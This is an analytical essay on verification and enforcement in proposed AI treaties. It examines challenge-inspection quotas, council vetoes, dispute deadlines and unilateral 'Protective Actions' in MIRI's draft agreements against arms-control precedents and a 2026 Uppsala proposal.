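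After the United States lowered its figure to seven, Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, told him that the talks had reached "a complete impasse" over the quota. In *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for Science and Technology*, Wiesner mentioned a fallback of five or six inspections but saw no evidence that Moscow would accept it. In April the United States and Britain reportedly offered instead to pool about 30 inspections over seven years, or slightly more than four a year. According to a newspaper report from the time, Papers Past's *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, Khrushchev had just hinted that he might withdraw his own offer of two or three.

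ICAAD's *Brief Summary--Current Status Geneva Test Ban Negotiations*, a background paper in an online archive, reports that American negotiators had objected during the Geneva talks to a quota "based on a purely political decision". Politics also influenced the Americans' own numbers. The U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* records that officials in the Kennedy administration disagreed about how many inspections they needed. Better seismology may explain part of the fall from 20 to seven, but Daley argues that neither seven nor three came from a technical expert. Each number reflected how much uncertainty a government would accept.

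Daley notes that in 1963 the two sides disagreed about inspection procedures and the treaty's wording as well as the number of inspections, and Wiesner suspected that the Soviet Union might not want a test ban at all. A government that would rather not sign a treaty can easily use a quota as a pretext. Even so, the dispute suggests that the United States and China would not simply accept MIRI's guess. The negotiators of 1963 could at least estimate how many earthquakes a year might be mistaken for tests, but nobody has a comparable figure for buildings that might be mistaken for secret AI data centres.

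Unlike the 1963 proposals, the book draft lets the council change the number later. That could help negotiators start with a low quota and raise it if leads accumulated. It could also make the first number harder to agree on, because after a government accepted 20, a majority of the council could raise the limit to 100 over its objections, or lower it to one and leave its rival practically free of inspections.

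A pooled quota, like the one offered in April 1963, might suit AI better than a fixed annual limit. Under the book draft, states would have 120 days to find their clusters and register them with the ISIA, and suspicion would probably be greatest in those months. Twenty inspections a year come to 140 over seven years. If the agency could draw on all 140 from the start, it could carry out 50 in the first four months and still have 90 for the rest of the period, without raising the total.

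## The US–China draft: both governments must approve an inspection

MIRI published the US–China draft, by Scher and colleagues, in November 2025, two months after the book came out. It keeps most of the book draft's inspection clause, including the 24-hour deadline for access and the limit of 20 inspections a year, but changes who must approve an inspection. In the book draft, a majority of a 15-member Executive Council can approve a challenge inspection. In the US–China draft, the council begins with two members, the United States and China, and both must approve, so either government can block an inspection of itself.

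The other institutions are smaller too. Under the book draft, all member states, each with one vote, meet in a conference at least once a year and elect ten of the council's members. The US–China draft replaces this with a review conference every three years. A Coalition Technical Body (CTB) takes over the work of the ISIA, but the United States and China can each veto its decisions. Inspectors work for the ISIA in the book draft, whereas Article V of the US–China draft has the member states conduct challenge inspections, so the team could consist of government officials.

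The November 2025 clause is still current, since neither of two publications from 2026 changes it. MIRI's summary says that the council acts by "unanimous consensus". According to the conference record, the paper appeared in July in the proceedings of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) conference. That version omits the appendices, which contain the treaty text, and Scher and colleagues direct readers to the full paper for them.

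### Three defaults

Diplomats call an inspection procedure "red-light" if inspections go ahead unless a council stops them, and "green-light" if they need the council's approval. The Chemical Weapons Convention uses a red-light procedure, and both MIRI drafts use a green-light procedure.

| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Book draft | US–China draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the council does nothing | Inspection goes ahead | No inspection | No inspection |
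| Votes that decide | 31 of 41 to stop it | 8 of 15 to approve it | 2 of 2 to approve it |
| Can the suspected state vote? | No | Yes | Yes, if it is on the council |

The convention's voting rules make an inspection very hard to stop. If the requesting and inspected states both have seats on the OPCW's council, 39 members can vote, and the inspection goes ahead if nine of them support it, abstain or stay away.

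Scher and colleagues nevertheless name the convention as the model for their challenge inspections. They quote the passage that gives every member the right to request one, but they stop halfway through the sentence. In the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, the rest of the sentence gives the member a right "to have this inspection conducted anywhere without delay". The US–China draft keeps only the right to request an inspection.

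The Chemical Weapons Convention also bars its council's deliberations from delaying an inspection. The US–China draft, like the book draft, sets no deadline for its council, so a government that did not want to be seen blocking a request could stall it by repeatedly asking for more information.

### A Chinese request to visit an American base

Suppose Chinese satellites photograph a new cooling plant at a US Air Force base in Utah, and Beijing suspects that an undeclared cluster of 3,000 H100-equivalents is running there.

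Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's rule, the United States would have 12 hours to get 31 council members to vote against the inspection. The Western and Eastern European groups have 15 seats on the OPCW's council, and the United States usually holds one of them. Even with the other 14 votes, it would need 17 more from Africa, Asia and Latin America. It would almost certainly lose and have to admit the inspectors, though managed access would let it shield the rest of the base.

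The United States might refuse a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, because the American law that implements the convention allows the president to deny an inspection that may threaten national security. But a refusal would break the convention, and the inspection team's report on how much access it got would go to every member.

Under the book draft, China would need eight votes to inspect an American base. If Russia sided with China, and Britain and France with the United States, China would need the support of six of the ten elected members. To inspect a Chinese base, the United States would start with three votes and need five more. Neither government could therefore be sure of winning a majority vote, though the United States would have slightly better odds.

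The book draft also requires a quorum of two thirds, so at least ten of the 15 members must attend. Six could prevent a vote by staying away, even if the other nine wanted the inspection. The United States, Britain and France could do this with only three elected members. A boycott would not work under the convention's rule, because an inspection goes ahead if the council fails to meet.

If China asks to inspect a US base under the US–China draft, the United States can refuse without giving a reason, which ends the request. The United States would also have learned what China knows about the base, and might be able to work out how China found out. A Chinese government that expected a veto might therefore prefer to say nothing and keep watching the base.

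A veto under the US–China draft would also comply with the agreement, which gives each government the right to vote no, and the 24-hour deadline for access would never begin. Under the convention or the book draft, a government that kept out an approved inspection would be breaking its obligations.

The United States might still approve an inspection of one of its own sites, because it may want to inspect a site in China the following month, and China could answer one veto with another. The two governments could even trade inspections, one base for another. Reciprocity would work well for false alarms, when each side values access to the other's sites more than the privacy of its own, but badly for a real secret project, because the government running it would probably give up an inspection abroad to protect it.

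China could draw some conclusions from a veto. Suppose one in five suspected sites contains a hidden cluster and a guilty government always blocks the visit. If innocent governments block half of all requests because they have other secrets to protect, a veto raises the probability of a hidden cluster from 20% to 33%. If they block only one request in ten, the probability rises to 71%. An air force base has plenty of other secrets, so 33% is probably closer in this case.

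### Why the drafters gave both governments a veto

Scher and colleagues argue that a country's power in the council should reflect its power in the world. They estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the two countries paused together but nobody enforced the rules elsewhere, the next competitor might catch up in a couple of years. An agreement therefore needs both governments, and Scher and colleagues expect powerful states to join only if it serves their security and economic interests. They also think a small council can change the rules faster as the technology develops.

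Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* quotes the legal scholars Eric Posner and Alan Sykes, who note that moving a voting rule from a majority towards unanimity makes decisions harder to reach but means fewer states can be outvoted. Protection from being outvoted may be worth some delay when states are deciding on a budget or a new limit on training, but it defeats the purpose of a challenge inspection, because others most need to outvote the state that has something to hide.

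Scher and colleagues mostly give reasons for requiring consensus in the general running of the agreement. They do not explain why a single inspection needs the same consensus as an amendment, or why they dropped the book draft's majority vote. They also call challenge inspections "a critical function", which is hard to reconcile with letting the suspected government block them.

The best defence of the veto is that neither government would sign without it. In the final talks on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, China objected to letting a simple majority approve inspections, and the negotiators raised the requirement to 30 of 51 votes. The American law on chemical inspections suggests that the United States, too, wants the final decision on inspections of its most sensitive sites. An agreement with a veto might be worth more than a stricter one that either country fails to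 ratify.

However, both countries joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997 and accepted, at least on paper, that they could not block an inspection of themselves. That weakens the claim that they would never agree to such a rule for AI, though neither has been inspected under the convention's rule, and both probably care more about AI than about chemical weapons.

Negotiators could protect the two governments without requiring both to approve every inspection. Scher and colleagues cite the American–Soviet and American–Russian nuclear treaties as precedents for having the parties verify each other's compliance. Under New START, an annual quota and a restriction to agreed bases protected both sides, and neither needed the other's vote for each inspection. The US–China draft already has a quota, so it could let each government use, say, three of the 20 inspections without the other's consent.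 Three visits would not find a cluster by chance, but they might be enough to follow up the strongest leads.

A smaller change would require little amendment to the text. The council may delegate specific powers to the CTB, subject to each member's veto. If it delegated the approval of inspections, a request could go ahead unless Washington or Beijing objected. Neither government could then delay a request by doing nothing, though either could still block it openly.

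### What each government could find out alone

In addition to challenge inspections, Article X provides for the United States and China each to run an independent verification effort, built on their existing intelligence agencies. The CTB must give both governments all the information it receives or produces, unfiltered, including declarations, monitoring data and inspection results. The book draft is more restrictive, since the ISIA shares information about declared training runs only if it finds a violation.

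Scher and colleagues believe that both governments would insist on analysing the evidence themselves. This is probably right, since neither government is likely to trust an international body's word about its main rival. Having two separate analyses also gives some protection if the CTB makes a mistake or if one government pressures the CTB's staff.

The size of the cluster affects how well these efforts could replace a blocked inspection. Scher and colleagues rate each method's usefulness for international verification at several cluster sizes. The last column of the table below adds what a suspected government could do to obstruct each method.

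| Method | 10,000 H100-equivalents | 1,000 | 100 | Obstruction by the suspected government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite and aerial images | Very useful | Somewhat useful | Not rated useful | Disguise the site, in breach of the agreement |
| Electricity monitoring | Very useful | Not rated useful | Not rated useful | Withhold or falsify data |
| Interviews and human intelligence | Somewhat useful | Somewhat useful | Somewhat useful | Supervise interviews, catch spies |
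| Whistleblowers | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Watch and intimidate staff |
| Inspections | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Veto a challenge inspection |

A veto matters least for the largest clusters, because satellites and power data can reveal them. For a cluster of 3,000 H100-equivalents, as in the Utah base example, China would have much weaker evidence and would probably need an inspection to find out what the cooling plant was for.

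Separate efforts could also reach opposite conclusions. Chinese analysts might be convinced that the base housed an AI cluster while the Americans insisted that it did not, and other countries would have to choose whom to believe. Inspectors approved by both sides would give everyone the same facts. Intelligence agencies can rarely do this without revealing their sources.

The agreement gives each government much more power at declared sites. Before a training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP can begin, American and Chinese inspectors at the facility must both approve it in writing. At an undeclared site, either government can block the inspection itself. This difference gives a government planning a forbidden run a further reason to keep its cluster off the register.

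Inspectors at declared sites might still find clues about secret ones. The CTB could place American and Chinese auditors in high-risk organisations, arrange interviews with researchers and keep track of where they work. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom probably only hundreds are critical to developing the most advanced models. If 50 of those people left their jobs within a few weeks and nobody could say where they had gone, the other government would have a good reason to investigate. But it would still need its rival's consent to visit the site where it thought they were working.

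Article V might also get inspectors in without a council vote. While states are registering and consolidating their chips, it obliges them to give monitors timely access to "relevant facilities", transport hubs and records. China could argue that the base in Utah was relevant. The United States could reply that it had no chips there to register, and could veto any CTB decision to the contrary.

The rule on unfiltered information also creates a problem for informants. Suppose a Chinese engineer tells the CTB about a hidden cluster in China. One paragraph of Article X requires the CTB to protect the engineer's identity except when disclosure is strictly necessary. Another requires it to pass everything it receives to both governments, including the one hiding the cluster. Even with the name removed, a detailed report might reveal who wrote it, and the cluster's operators would have a warning.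 The engineer would do better to report directly to the United States, since the draft's whistleblower protections also cover such reports.

Governments would have a similar reason to withhold intelligence from the CTB. If the United States gave it a satellite image of a suspected Chinese site, China would receive the image too. Scher and colleagues mention the "third party rule", which bars an agency from passing on shared intelligence without its source's permission, but they do not reconcile it with the duty to share everything. Unless negotiators made an exception, the CTB's analysts might see little of the best intelligence, and the council would rarely have grounds to start an inspection on their advice.

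### The other member states

Any member state may request a challenge inspection, but only council members vote on it. The council can invite selected states to join its discussions and see sensitive information. Because the council decides by consensus, either the United States or China could keep a state out of these discussions, even the state that requested the inspection.

The rule is much tougher on other countries than on the United States and China. If the two governments both suspected a data centre in India, they could approve a visit without India's vote, although India would still have a say over who was on the team. India, however, would need China's approval for an inspection of a Chinese site. Allies might also get some protection, since the United States could block a visit to Britain and China could block one to Pakistan, so the clause would work best against a country that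 neither wanted to protect.

Other countries also have little influence over the rules. Amendments take effect once the council agrees, and the council's members fund the regular budget. A state that disliked an amendment could leave on 12 months' notice, but during that time it would have to give up or disable its covered chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. Under the book draft, it could instead seek one of the five council seats that come up for election each year.

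Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, is in an even more awkward position. Scher and colleagues hope that it would declare itself bound by the agreement without formally joining, much as it does with the NPT, and accept routine inspections, challenge inspections or both. Beijing and Washington could then approve an inspection of Taiwan, which would not have a member's right to request one. It is also unclear who would approve the inspectors on Taiwan's behalf, because the draft gives that right to the "Party being inspected" and Taiwan would not be a Party.

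Scher and colleagues expect that the council may admit other powerful states, or states with particular influence over AI, which could include the Netherlands, where ASML makes its lithography machines. But because the council decides by consensus, each new member would also get a veto. If every member independently supported 90% of justified requests, a council of two would approve 81% of them, a council of five 59%, and a council of 15 only 21%. To add members without making inspections rarer, the drafters would have to give up consensus, at least for this decision.

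The draft requires both governments to approve an inspection of a suspected data centre. If a member state could not get an inspection, the draft would still let it attack the data centre on its own, given credible evidence that someone there was trying to build superintelligence.

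## From refusal or finding to penalty in the MIRI drafts

In the US–China draft, Article XI covers disputes and Article XII covers Protective Actions, which are coercive measures ranging from cyberattacks to military strikes. Scher and colleagues set dispute deadlines in hours and days, hoping that governments would wait for a ruling before using force. The book draft has almost the same two articles, but a majority of the council can make the ruling.

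### From complaint to penalty

Any member state can open a dispute by telling another government that it suspects a violation or finds a situation ambiguous. It must also inform the council and the CTB's Director-General. If the other government's explanation does not settle the matter, the state that raised it can ask the council for help, including an inspection. The council shares the relevant information it holds. It may also have the CTB collect documents, hold closed technical sessions and suggest a solution.

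If the council finds a violation, it can order extra monitoring or restrictions on AI work, require the state to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend that members take Protective Actions.

| Step | Time allowed in the US–China draft | Difference in the book draft |
|---|---|---|
| Accuser notifies the suspected government | Start of the clock | None |
| Suspected government acknowledges the complaint | 36 hours | None |
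| Suspected government explains itself | 5 days | None |
| Council decides on an inspection | **No deadline**; consensus | No clear deadline; majority |
| Suspected government opens the site | 24 hours after the council's call | 24 hours after the ISIA's call |
| Accuser and suspected government approve the inspectors | **No deadline** | None |
| Inspectors report to the council | **No deadline** | None |
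| Council decides whether there was a violation | **No deadline**; consensus | Majority |
| Council chooses a penalty | **No deadline**; consensus | Majority |
| A single state takes Protective Actions | At any point, given credible evidence | None |
| Council reviews the Protective Actions | **No deadline**; consensus | Majority; the council also reports to all members |

All three firm deadlines before a penalty apply to the suspected government, and none to the council. Even if the council approved an inspection at once, the deadlines would allow six days, five for the explanation and one for access. The total would be seven and a half days if the five days start with the acknowledgement, which the text leaves unclear. In six days, a cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents could reach the training limit about five times over. An accuser can save time by skipping the explanation, because Article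 X lets it request an inspection directly.

Experience under the Chemical Weapons Convention suggests that the steps without deadlines could take much longer. In April 2020, OPCW investigators concluded that the Syrian air force had used chemical weapons three years earlier. In July, the OPCW's council gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons and the places where it had made and stored them. Syria did not comply. In April 2021, a year after the finding, the conference of all member states imposed a fairly mild penalty by suspending Syria's voting rights.

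Article XII of the Chemical Weapons Convention gives the power to recommend sanctions to the OPCW's conference of member states, where the accused state has one vote among 193. Scher and colleagues say that their council's penalties follow this article, but they describe it as giving that power to the OPCW's council. The US–China draft gives its review conference no role in penalties. In the book draft, the conference of member states considers compliance matters that the council reports, but the text doesn't specify what the conference can do about them.

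The US–China draft also mentions a penalty that would not require sanctions or military force. Chips in declared data centres might have a feature that lets the council shut them down remotely if it cannot verify compliance. A government that refused an inspection could then lose the use of its legal chips, but only if the council agreed to shut them down. In their notes on withdrawal, Scher and colleagues suggest a stronger version in which the United States and China could each permanently disable the other's clusters without needing the other's vote. They left this version out of the draft, and a hidden cluster would presumably lack the shutdown feature anyway.

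### When a government refuses

Both drafts say that a state "must" grant access within 24 hours, so a government that refuses an approved inspection breaks Article X. Neither draft attaches a penalty to refusal. Article X does say that mistreating whistleblowers or revealing their identities is a violation, and it refers both to the council for penalties. A refusing government could argue that the drafters would have written the same about inspections if they had meant it. The word "must" makes that argument weak, but one more sentence in Article X would rule it out.

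A government could also comply in part, for example by admitting inspectors on time and showing them three halls but keeping the fourth locked because it contains military equipment. The drafts have no managed access rules that set how much a government must show, so the council would have to decide case by case whether partial access counts as a refusal.

The council's voting rule matters more than the missing sentence. Under the US–China draft, the United States and China would seldom need to refuse an inspection, since either can vote against it. But a government might vote for an inspection to avoid looking guilty and then keep the site closed. The other government would then ask the council to find a violation, and the accused government could vote no, because the draft does not bar it from voting on its own case.

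The consensus rule covers "proactive" decisions, a term the draft does not define. The accuser could claim that a finding reacts to events and so needs no consensus. With two members this would change nothing, because a majority still requires both votes. Excluding the accused government would not help much either, because the accuser would then be the only judge. A council of two therefore cannot fairly settle a dispute between its own members under any voting rule. The draft would have to involve someone else, such as a panel of other member states.

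Scher and colleagues suggest in their notes that the council could take its recommendations to the UN General Assembly and Security Council, as the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. A deadlocked council would have no recommendation to take, and both governments also have vetoes in the Security Council. Scher and colleagues also mention the International Court of Justice, but under the convention a dispute goes there only if both sides agree.

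Smaller states would face a real risk of punishment. If India refused an inspection that the United States and China had approved, those two governments could find a violation and call for sanctions. Under the book draft, a majority of the council could do the same to the United States or China. That would probably be politically difficult, but the accused government's vote alone could not prevent it.

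Refusing an inspection would not by itself justify an attack. Article XII requires evidence of work towards superintelligence in breach of Article I or Articles IV to VIII, and the inspection clause is in Article X, which is not on that list. An attacker could still cite the refusal as evidence of a hidden cluster, which would breach Article V.

Iraq is the closest historical case, and Scher and colleagues cite it as a precedent. After Iraq obstructed UN weapons inspectors, the United States and Britain bombed it for four days in December 1998, in Operation Desert Fox. The inspectors had left just before the bombing and did not return until November 2002, so the use of force left the outside world without inspections for nearly four years.

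### A single state can attack without a vote

Under Article XII, a member state may take Protective Actions if it has "credible evidence" that a government or anyone else is trying to build superintelligence, or is about to. It may sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize the chips or bomb the data centre. It does not have to get the council's approval or request an inspection first.

An inspection requires "credible information" and the consent of both the United States and China, yet a single government can decide to strike under a similar-sounding standard. The draft defines neither standard. In the earlier example of a US Air Force base in Utah, the United States could veto a Chinese request to inspect the base, and China could then decide on its own that its satellite images were credible enough for a strike.

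On a careful reading, Article XII should require more than pictures of a cooling plant to justify an attack, because it covers only activities aimed at superintelligence and the pictures do not show what the chips are doing. Article II presumes that aim whenever someone breaks the training limits without the CTB's authorisation, which makes the attacker's case easier. The attacker would still need evidence of a training run, usually from an insider's report, intercepted communications or an inspection, but the attacking government would be judging its own evidence.

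The presumption is also very broad. Scher and colleagues set the ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP below the level at which they expect models to be dangerous with 2025 algorithms, to leave a margin for progress. A run slightly above the ceiling would therefore count as an attempt to build superintelligence, even though the drafters might not expect the resulting model to be harmful. An attack would still have to be necessary and proportionate, which ought to rule out bombing in such a case, but nobody would check beforehand whether it met those conditions.

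Under the draft, states should normally try other measures before force, including trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. The draft makes an exception for "emergencies and time-sensitive situations", which would cover most large hidden clusters because they could finish a forbidden run within days. Sanctions take months or years to work, if they work at all. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme. A cluster of 100 H100-equivalents would need about four months to reach the limit, so there might be time to try sanctions first.

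The attacker must publish a statement of its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop, though it can wait until "security permits". It must stop once the coalition certifies that the dangerous work has ended, once someone has verified that the hardware is surrendered or destroyed, or once the attacker itself decides that the threat is over. Under the book draft, an action also ends upon verification by "AIAI", a body that the draft never defines. Both drafts forbid permanent occupation and the use of an attack to seize territory, change a regime or extract resources.

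The other members promise not to treat a "measured" attack as a provocation and not to retaliate. Afterwards the council reviews whether the attack was necessary, proportionate and properly targeted, and it can penalise an attacker that fails. The United States or China could block a finding against itself. If either was the target, it could refuse to clear the attacker, and the draft doesn't say what happens then.

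That gap could be dangerous because the ban on retaliation protects only attacks that meet the draft's conditions, and a deadlocked council could not establish whether an attack had met them. The attacker would call the strike a Protective Action, the target would call it aggression, and each could claim to be following the agreement. The target could also file a complaint under Article XI about the misuse of Protective Actions, which the attacker would have 36 hours to acknowledge and five days to answer.

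### The case for writing force into the agreement

In a 2023 TIME op-ed, Yudkowsky called for a moratorium on advanced AI and wrote that countries should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike." Article XII puts that idea into treaty language. Scher and colleagues accept that an agreement could leave the provision implicit, as similar agreements often do. They include it because they think deterrence works better when everyone knows the consequences, and because a written clause can include limits on misuse. They describe narrow airstrikes as a last resort after diplomacy has failed.

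They also argue that states would act anyway, since no agreement can stop a government from doing what it believes its security requires. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) similarly expect capable nations to threaten sabotage against any AI project that seems to endanger their survival, and they want to channel that impulse into stable deterrence. If states would act anyway, leaving out Article XII would remove the public statement, the ban on occupation and the later review without removing governments' ability to use military force.

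MIRI's 2026 summary presents the whole draft as a way to avert military conflict by giving governments alternatives. The threat of force could still help inspectors, because a government with only ordinary military secrets to hide might prefer a visit to an airstrike and approve an inspection it would otherwise block. This could work well against a small state without powerful allies. The threat is less convincing between the United States and China, because each would know that the other might hesitate to bomb a nuclear power.

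The drafters describe the role of force inconsistently. The notes to Article XII call deterrence "core to the effectiveness of the agreement". MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025), published the same month, compares the agreement to wartime alliances and argues that their purpose is to defeat threats, because some actors want superintelligence too much to be deterred. Deterrence could work on some actors and not others. But if some governments or companies cannot be deterred, members should expect to use Article XII as well as threaten to use it.

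### Escalation and pretext

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposal by Hendrycks and two co-authors, would have the United States and China deter each other from dangerous AI projects by threatening sabotage. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis, who later co-wrote the US–China draft and *The Coalition*, objected that open attacks carry substantial risks of escalation, which makes it doubtful that a government would launch them.

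He also doubted that attacks would stop a project. A developer can restart training from a saved copy, and bombs or drones may miss some hardware if it is spread over many sites. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In the war games Abecassis had seen, sabotage slowed AI development on both sides but never halted it. A government that expects only a delay may decide that superintelligence is worth the risk, and its rival may then have to threaten targets unrelated to AI.

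His objection most relevant to inspections is that MAIM is circular. Its proponents say that the threat of attack would give states the leverage to demand inspections. But a state can't credibly threaten to respond unless it can tell when its rival has crossed the line, and it may need inspections to do that.

Abecassis recommended drawing the line earlier, at chip production or large concentrations of chips, which others can monitor more easily. The US–China draft does this, which makes most violations easier to recognise than a vague advance in AI capabilities. But if a government suspects a hidden cluster and its rival vetoes the inspection, the government must still decide, without the evidence an inspection would have provided, whether to attack.

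Escalation is a risk even if both governments act in good faith. A government might also use Article XII as a pretext, and there is a precedent involving a similar treaty right. The 1960 Treaty of Guarantee allowed Britain, Greece and Turkey each to act alone in Cyprus if they could not agree on a joint response, but only with the "sole aim" of restoring the constitutional order. Turkey invoked it when it invaded in 1974, after a coup backed by the Greek junta, and its troops are still in the north of the island. Article XII's limits are more detailed, but they too depend on the attacker's restraint or on a council that the attacker may be able to block.

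### The UN Charter and the people in the building

The UN Charter prohibits the threat or use of force against other states, with two exceptions. The Center for International Policy's *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint*, an analysis of the 2026 American strikes on Iran, lists these as Security Council authorisation and self-defence in response to an armed attack. The Lieber Institute's *When the Defender Is the Attacker and Does It Matter?* also includes self-defence against imminent attacks.

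Training an AI model is not an armed attack in the ordinary sense, and the developers might not intend to harm anyone. Article XII is meant to address this by declaring that superintelligence anywhere would threaten every member and that self-defence "may require pre-emptive actions". This argument requires treating a training run as an imminent attack because of what a later model might do, which is very hard to defend if the run is only slightly above the limit.

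Article 103 of the Charter weakens any argument that member states consented to such attacks by joining, because it gives a state's duties under the Charter priority over its duties under any other agreement. A government under attack would also probably withdraw its consent at once. Both drafts would allow attacks on states outside the agreement too, and those states would never have consented. A commenter on the forum post *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* knew of no treaty that permits force against a non-member that has not attacked first. The commenter added that Israel's 1981 strike on Iraq's Osirak reactor was unlawful and so no precedent. The Security Council unanimously condemned the strike.

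Scher and colleagues cite other precedents, including Stuxnet and the Israeli and American airstrikes on Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025. These show that powerful states sometimes attack dangerous programmes, but they do not make such attacks legal. The drafters also cite Chapter VII of the Charter, which provides a legal route to military action but requires a decision by the Security Council. Article XII lets a state attack without that decision.

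The law of war would then restrict how the state attacked. ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) explains that an attacker must treat a data centre as civilian unless it can conclude that the facility contributes effectively to military action or is intended to. A secret government cluster on an air base might meet that test, but a company's data centre might not, even if it were illegally training a very dangerous model. Even if the building is a lawful target, the attacker must weigh the harm to civilians who depend on it and look for less damaging ways to achieve the same result. The draft asks states to minimise such harm only "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements", which seems more permissive.

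Scher and colleagues think that others could probably shut down an offending data centre without much collateral damage, but recent events give some reason for doubt. After attacks on Amazon's data centres in the United Arab Emirates in 2026, some banks reported outages and Amazon told customers to move their work to other regions, according to Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026). A fire at a French data centre in 2021 took more than 3.6 million web pages offline. A purpose-built secret cluster would have few outside users, but a hidden hall inside a commercial data centre could share its power and cooling with servers that hospitals rely on.

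The data centre would also have people inside. *Clouds of war*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), notes that civilian staff lose their protection only if they take a direct part in hostilities, and leaves open whether running a data centre for both civilian and military users could count. Engineers training a model in peacetime would have a strong claim to protection. Before an attacker could judge whether a strike was proportionate, it would need to know how many of them were in the building and what else the building housed.

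## The Alva Myrdal Centre proposal: inspections triggered by monitoring data

In both MIRI drafts, someone has to request a challenge inspection and the council has to approve it. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, a short June 2026 proposal by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, suggests instead that an unusual pattern of computing in monitoring data should automatically trigger an inspection, so that no state has to accuse another.

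The idea came out of a two-day research sprint that the Alva Myrdal Centre for Nuclear Disarmament at Uppsala University in Sweden ran in April 2026 for about 60 arms control professionals, early-career researchers and students. It appears in a blog post, not a treaty text, and the post covers the automatic right in one sentence. The post discusses what inspections an AI treaty would need if governments signed one, and does not address whether they would.

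### What the treaty data show

Andersson Sundén and colleagues used the centre's database of arms control agreements to examine 99 compliance mechanisms (provisions for checking whether states keep their promises) in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015.

In bilateral treaties, the two sides inspect each other 95% of the time. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, thirty Americans lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Multilateral treaties use inspectors from an international body 47.4% of the time. Andersson Sundén and colleagues see this as a strong precedent for a new AI inspectorate. Hundreds of states could not easily coordinate visits to one another, and a neutral body's findings are harder to dismiss as political.

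The precedent for neutral inspectors is weaker than it sounds. *Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, another product of the sprint, breaks down the same 99 mechanisms but counts 31 agreements instead of 33. In multilateral agreements, states inspect each other under 53% of the mechanisms (about 20), a body created by the treaty carries out inspections under 26% (about 10), and an existing outside body does so under 21% (about 8). Even multilateral treaties have therefore relied slightly more often on the parties' own inspectors than on both kinds of body combined. The case for neutral inspectors is stronger where states are likely to be hostile, since institutional bodies conduct 9 of the 13 challenge verifications in the data.

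Institutional inspectors use remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as inspectors from another party. The IAEA has cameras and seals in nuclear plants, and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) has a worldwide network of 337 facilities. Andersson Sundén and colleagues infer that an AI agency should rely mostly on remote monitoring and send inspectors when something looks wrong. But only about 21 of the 99 mechanisms use institutional inspectors, so a few cases could change the ratio considerably. The ratio also reflects what negotiators wrote into treaties, which may not be what worked.

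The Alva Myrdal Centre proposal identifies clauses protecting national technical means only in bilateral treaties, and suggests that such protection would be new in a multilateral one. It would be less new than the proposal suggests, because the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which is multilateral, already forbids its members to interfere with one another's technical means.

The sprint's participants disagreed on where to start. Chennery and colleagues would begin with bilateral oversight of AI companies and prepare an international inspectorate for later. In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026) scored agreements from 0 to 100 on the strength of their verification. The 1991 START I treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union scored highest, at 58.7, while the multilateral Biological Weapons Convention scored 18.8. They conclude that multilateral agreements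 have weaker verification even when the weapons are equally dangerous. Andersson Sundén and colleagues nevertheless think bilateral arrangements would be insufficient for AI, because companies in many countries develop it.

### A monitoring network and a right to inspect

The proposed agency would copy the OPCW's institutions, especially its way of working with industry, and the CTBTO's technical design. A Global AI Monitoring Network would collect data on electricity grids, chip exports and cloud customers' usage patterns, along with any operating data that companies volunteered. Inspectors would make routine visits to the most important facilities. They would also visit sites when a member state asked or when the data showed an anomaly.

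The third part is the challenge right, which an anomaly in computing activity would trigger automatically. What this adds is unclear, since the agency could already visit a site because of an anomaly. Presumably neither the suspected state nor a council could stop a challenge inspection, but Andersson Sundén and colleagues don't say so. They also don't specify the notice period, what inspectors could see or what would happen if a state refused.

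Wan and colleagues think that trigger-based rules could transfer from arms control to AI fairly easily, but that states would find deep access to AI systems or training data much harder to accept. An agreement could therefore trigger inspections automatically but allow inspectors to see very little on site.

The CTBTO is an odd model for an automatic right to inspect. Its stations can record a suspicious tremor, but a government must still request an inspection and the Executive Council must vote to approve it.

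Negotiators have tried before to separate inspections from accusations. In 1989, during the talks on the Chemical Weapons Convention, Britain proposed "ad hoc" inspections that would not imply any breach. Developing countries thought these too similar to challenge inspections and did not want more visits to their factories, so the idea failed. South Africa revived the idea of a purely technical inspection in 2000. The IAEA made more progress with its Additional Protocol, under which a visit to an undeclared place need not imply a breach.

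### Why nobody asks for a challenge inspection

Andersson Sundén and colleagues want inspections to be triggered automatically because, they argue, states do not use challenge inspections against a violator backed by a great power. They give no data for this claim in the post, and say they will use their findings on challenge inspections in later research.

Syria is the obvious test case. Russia supported the Assad government throughout the civil war, and Al-Bab (2019), a website on Middle Eastern politics, describes a small group of countries led by Russia as repeatedly trying to obstruct the OPCW's investigations there. In April 2018, after a chlorine attack on the town of Douma, the United States, France and Britain bombed three Syrian sites without having requested a challenge inspection of any of them.

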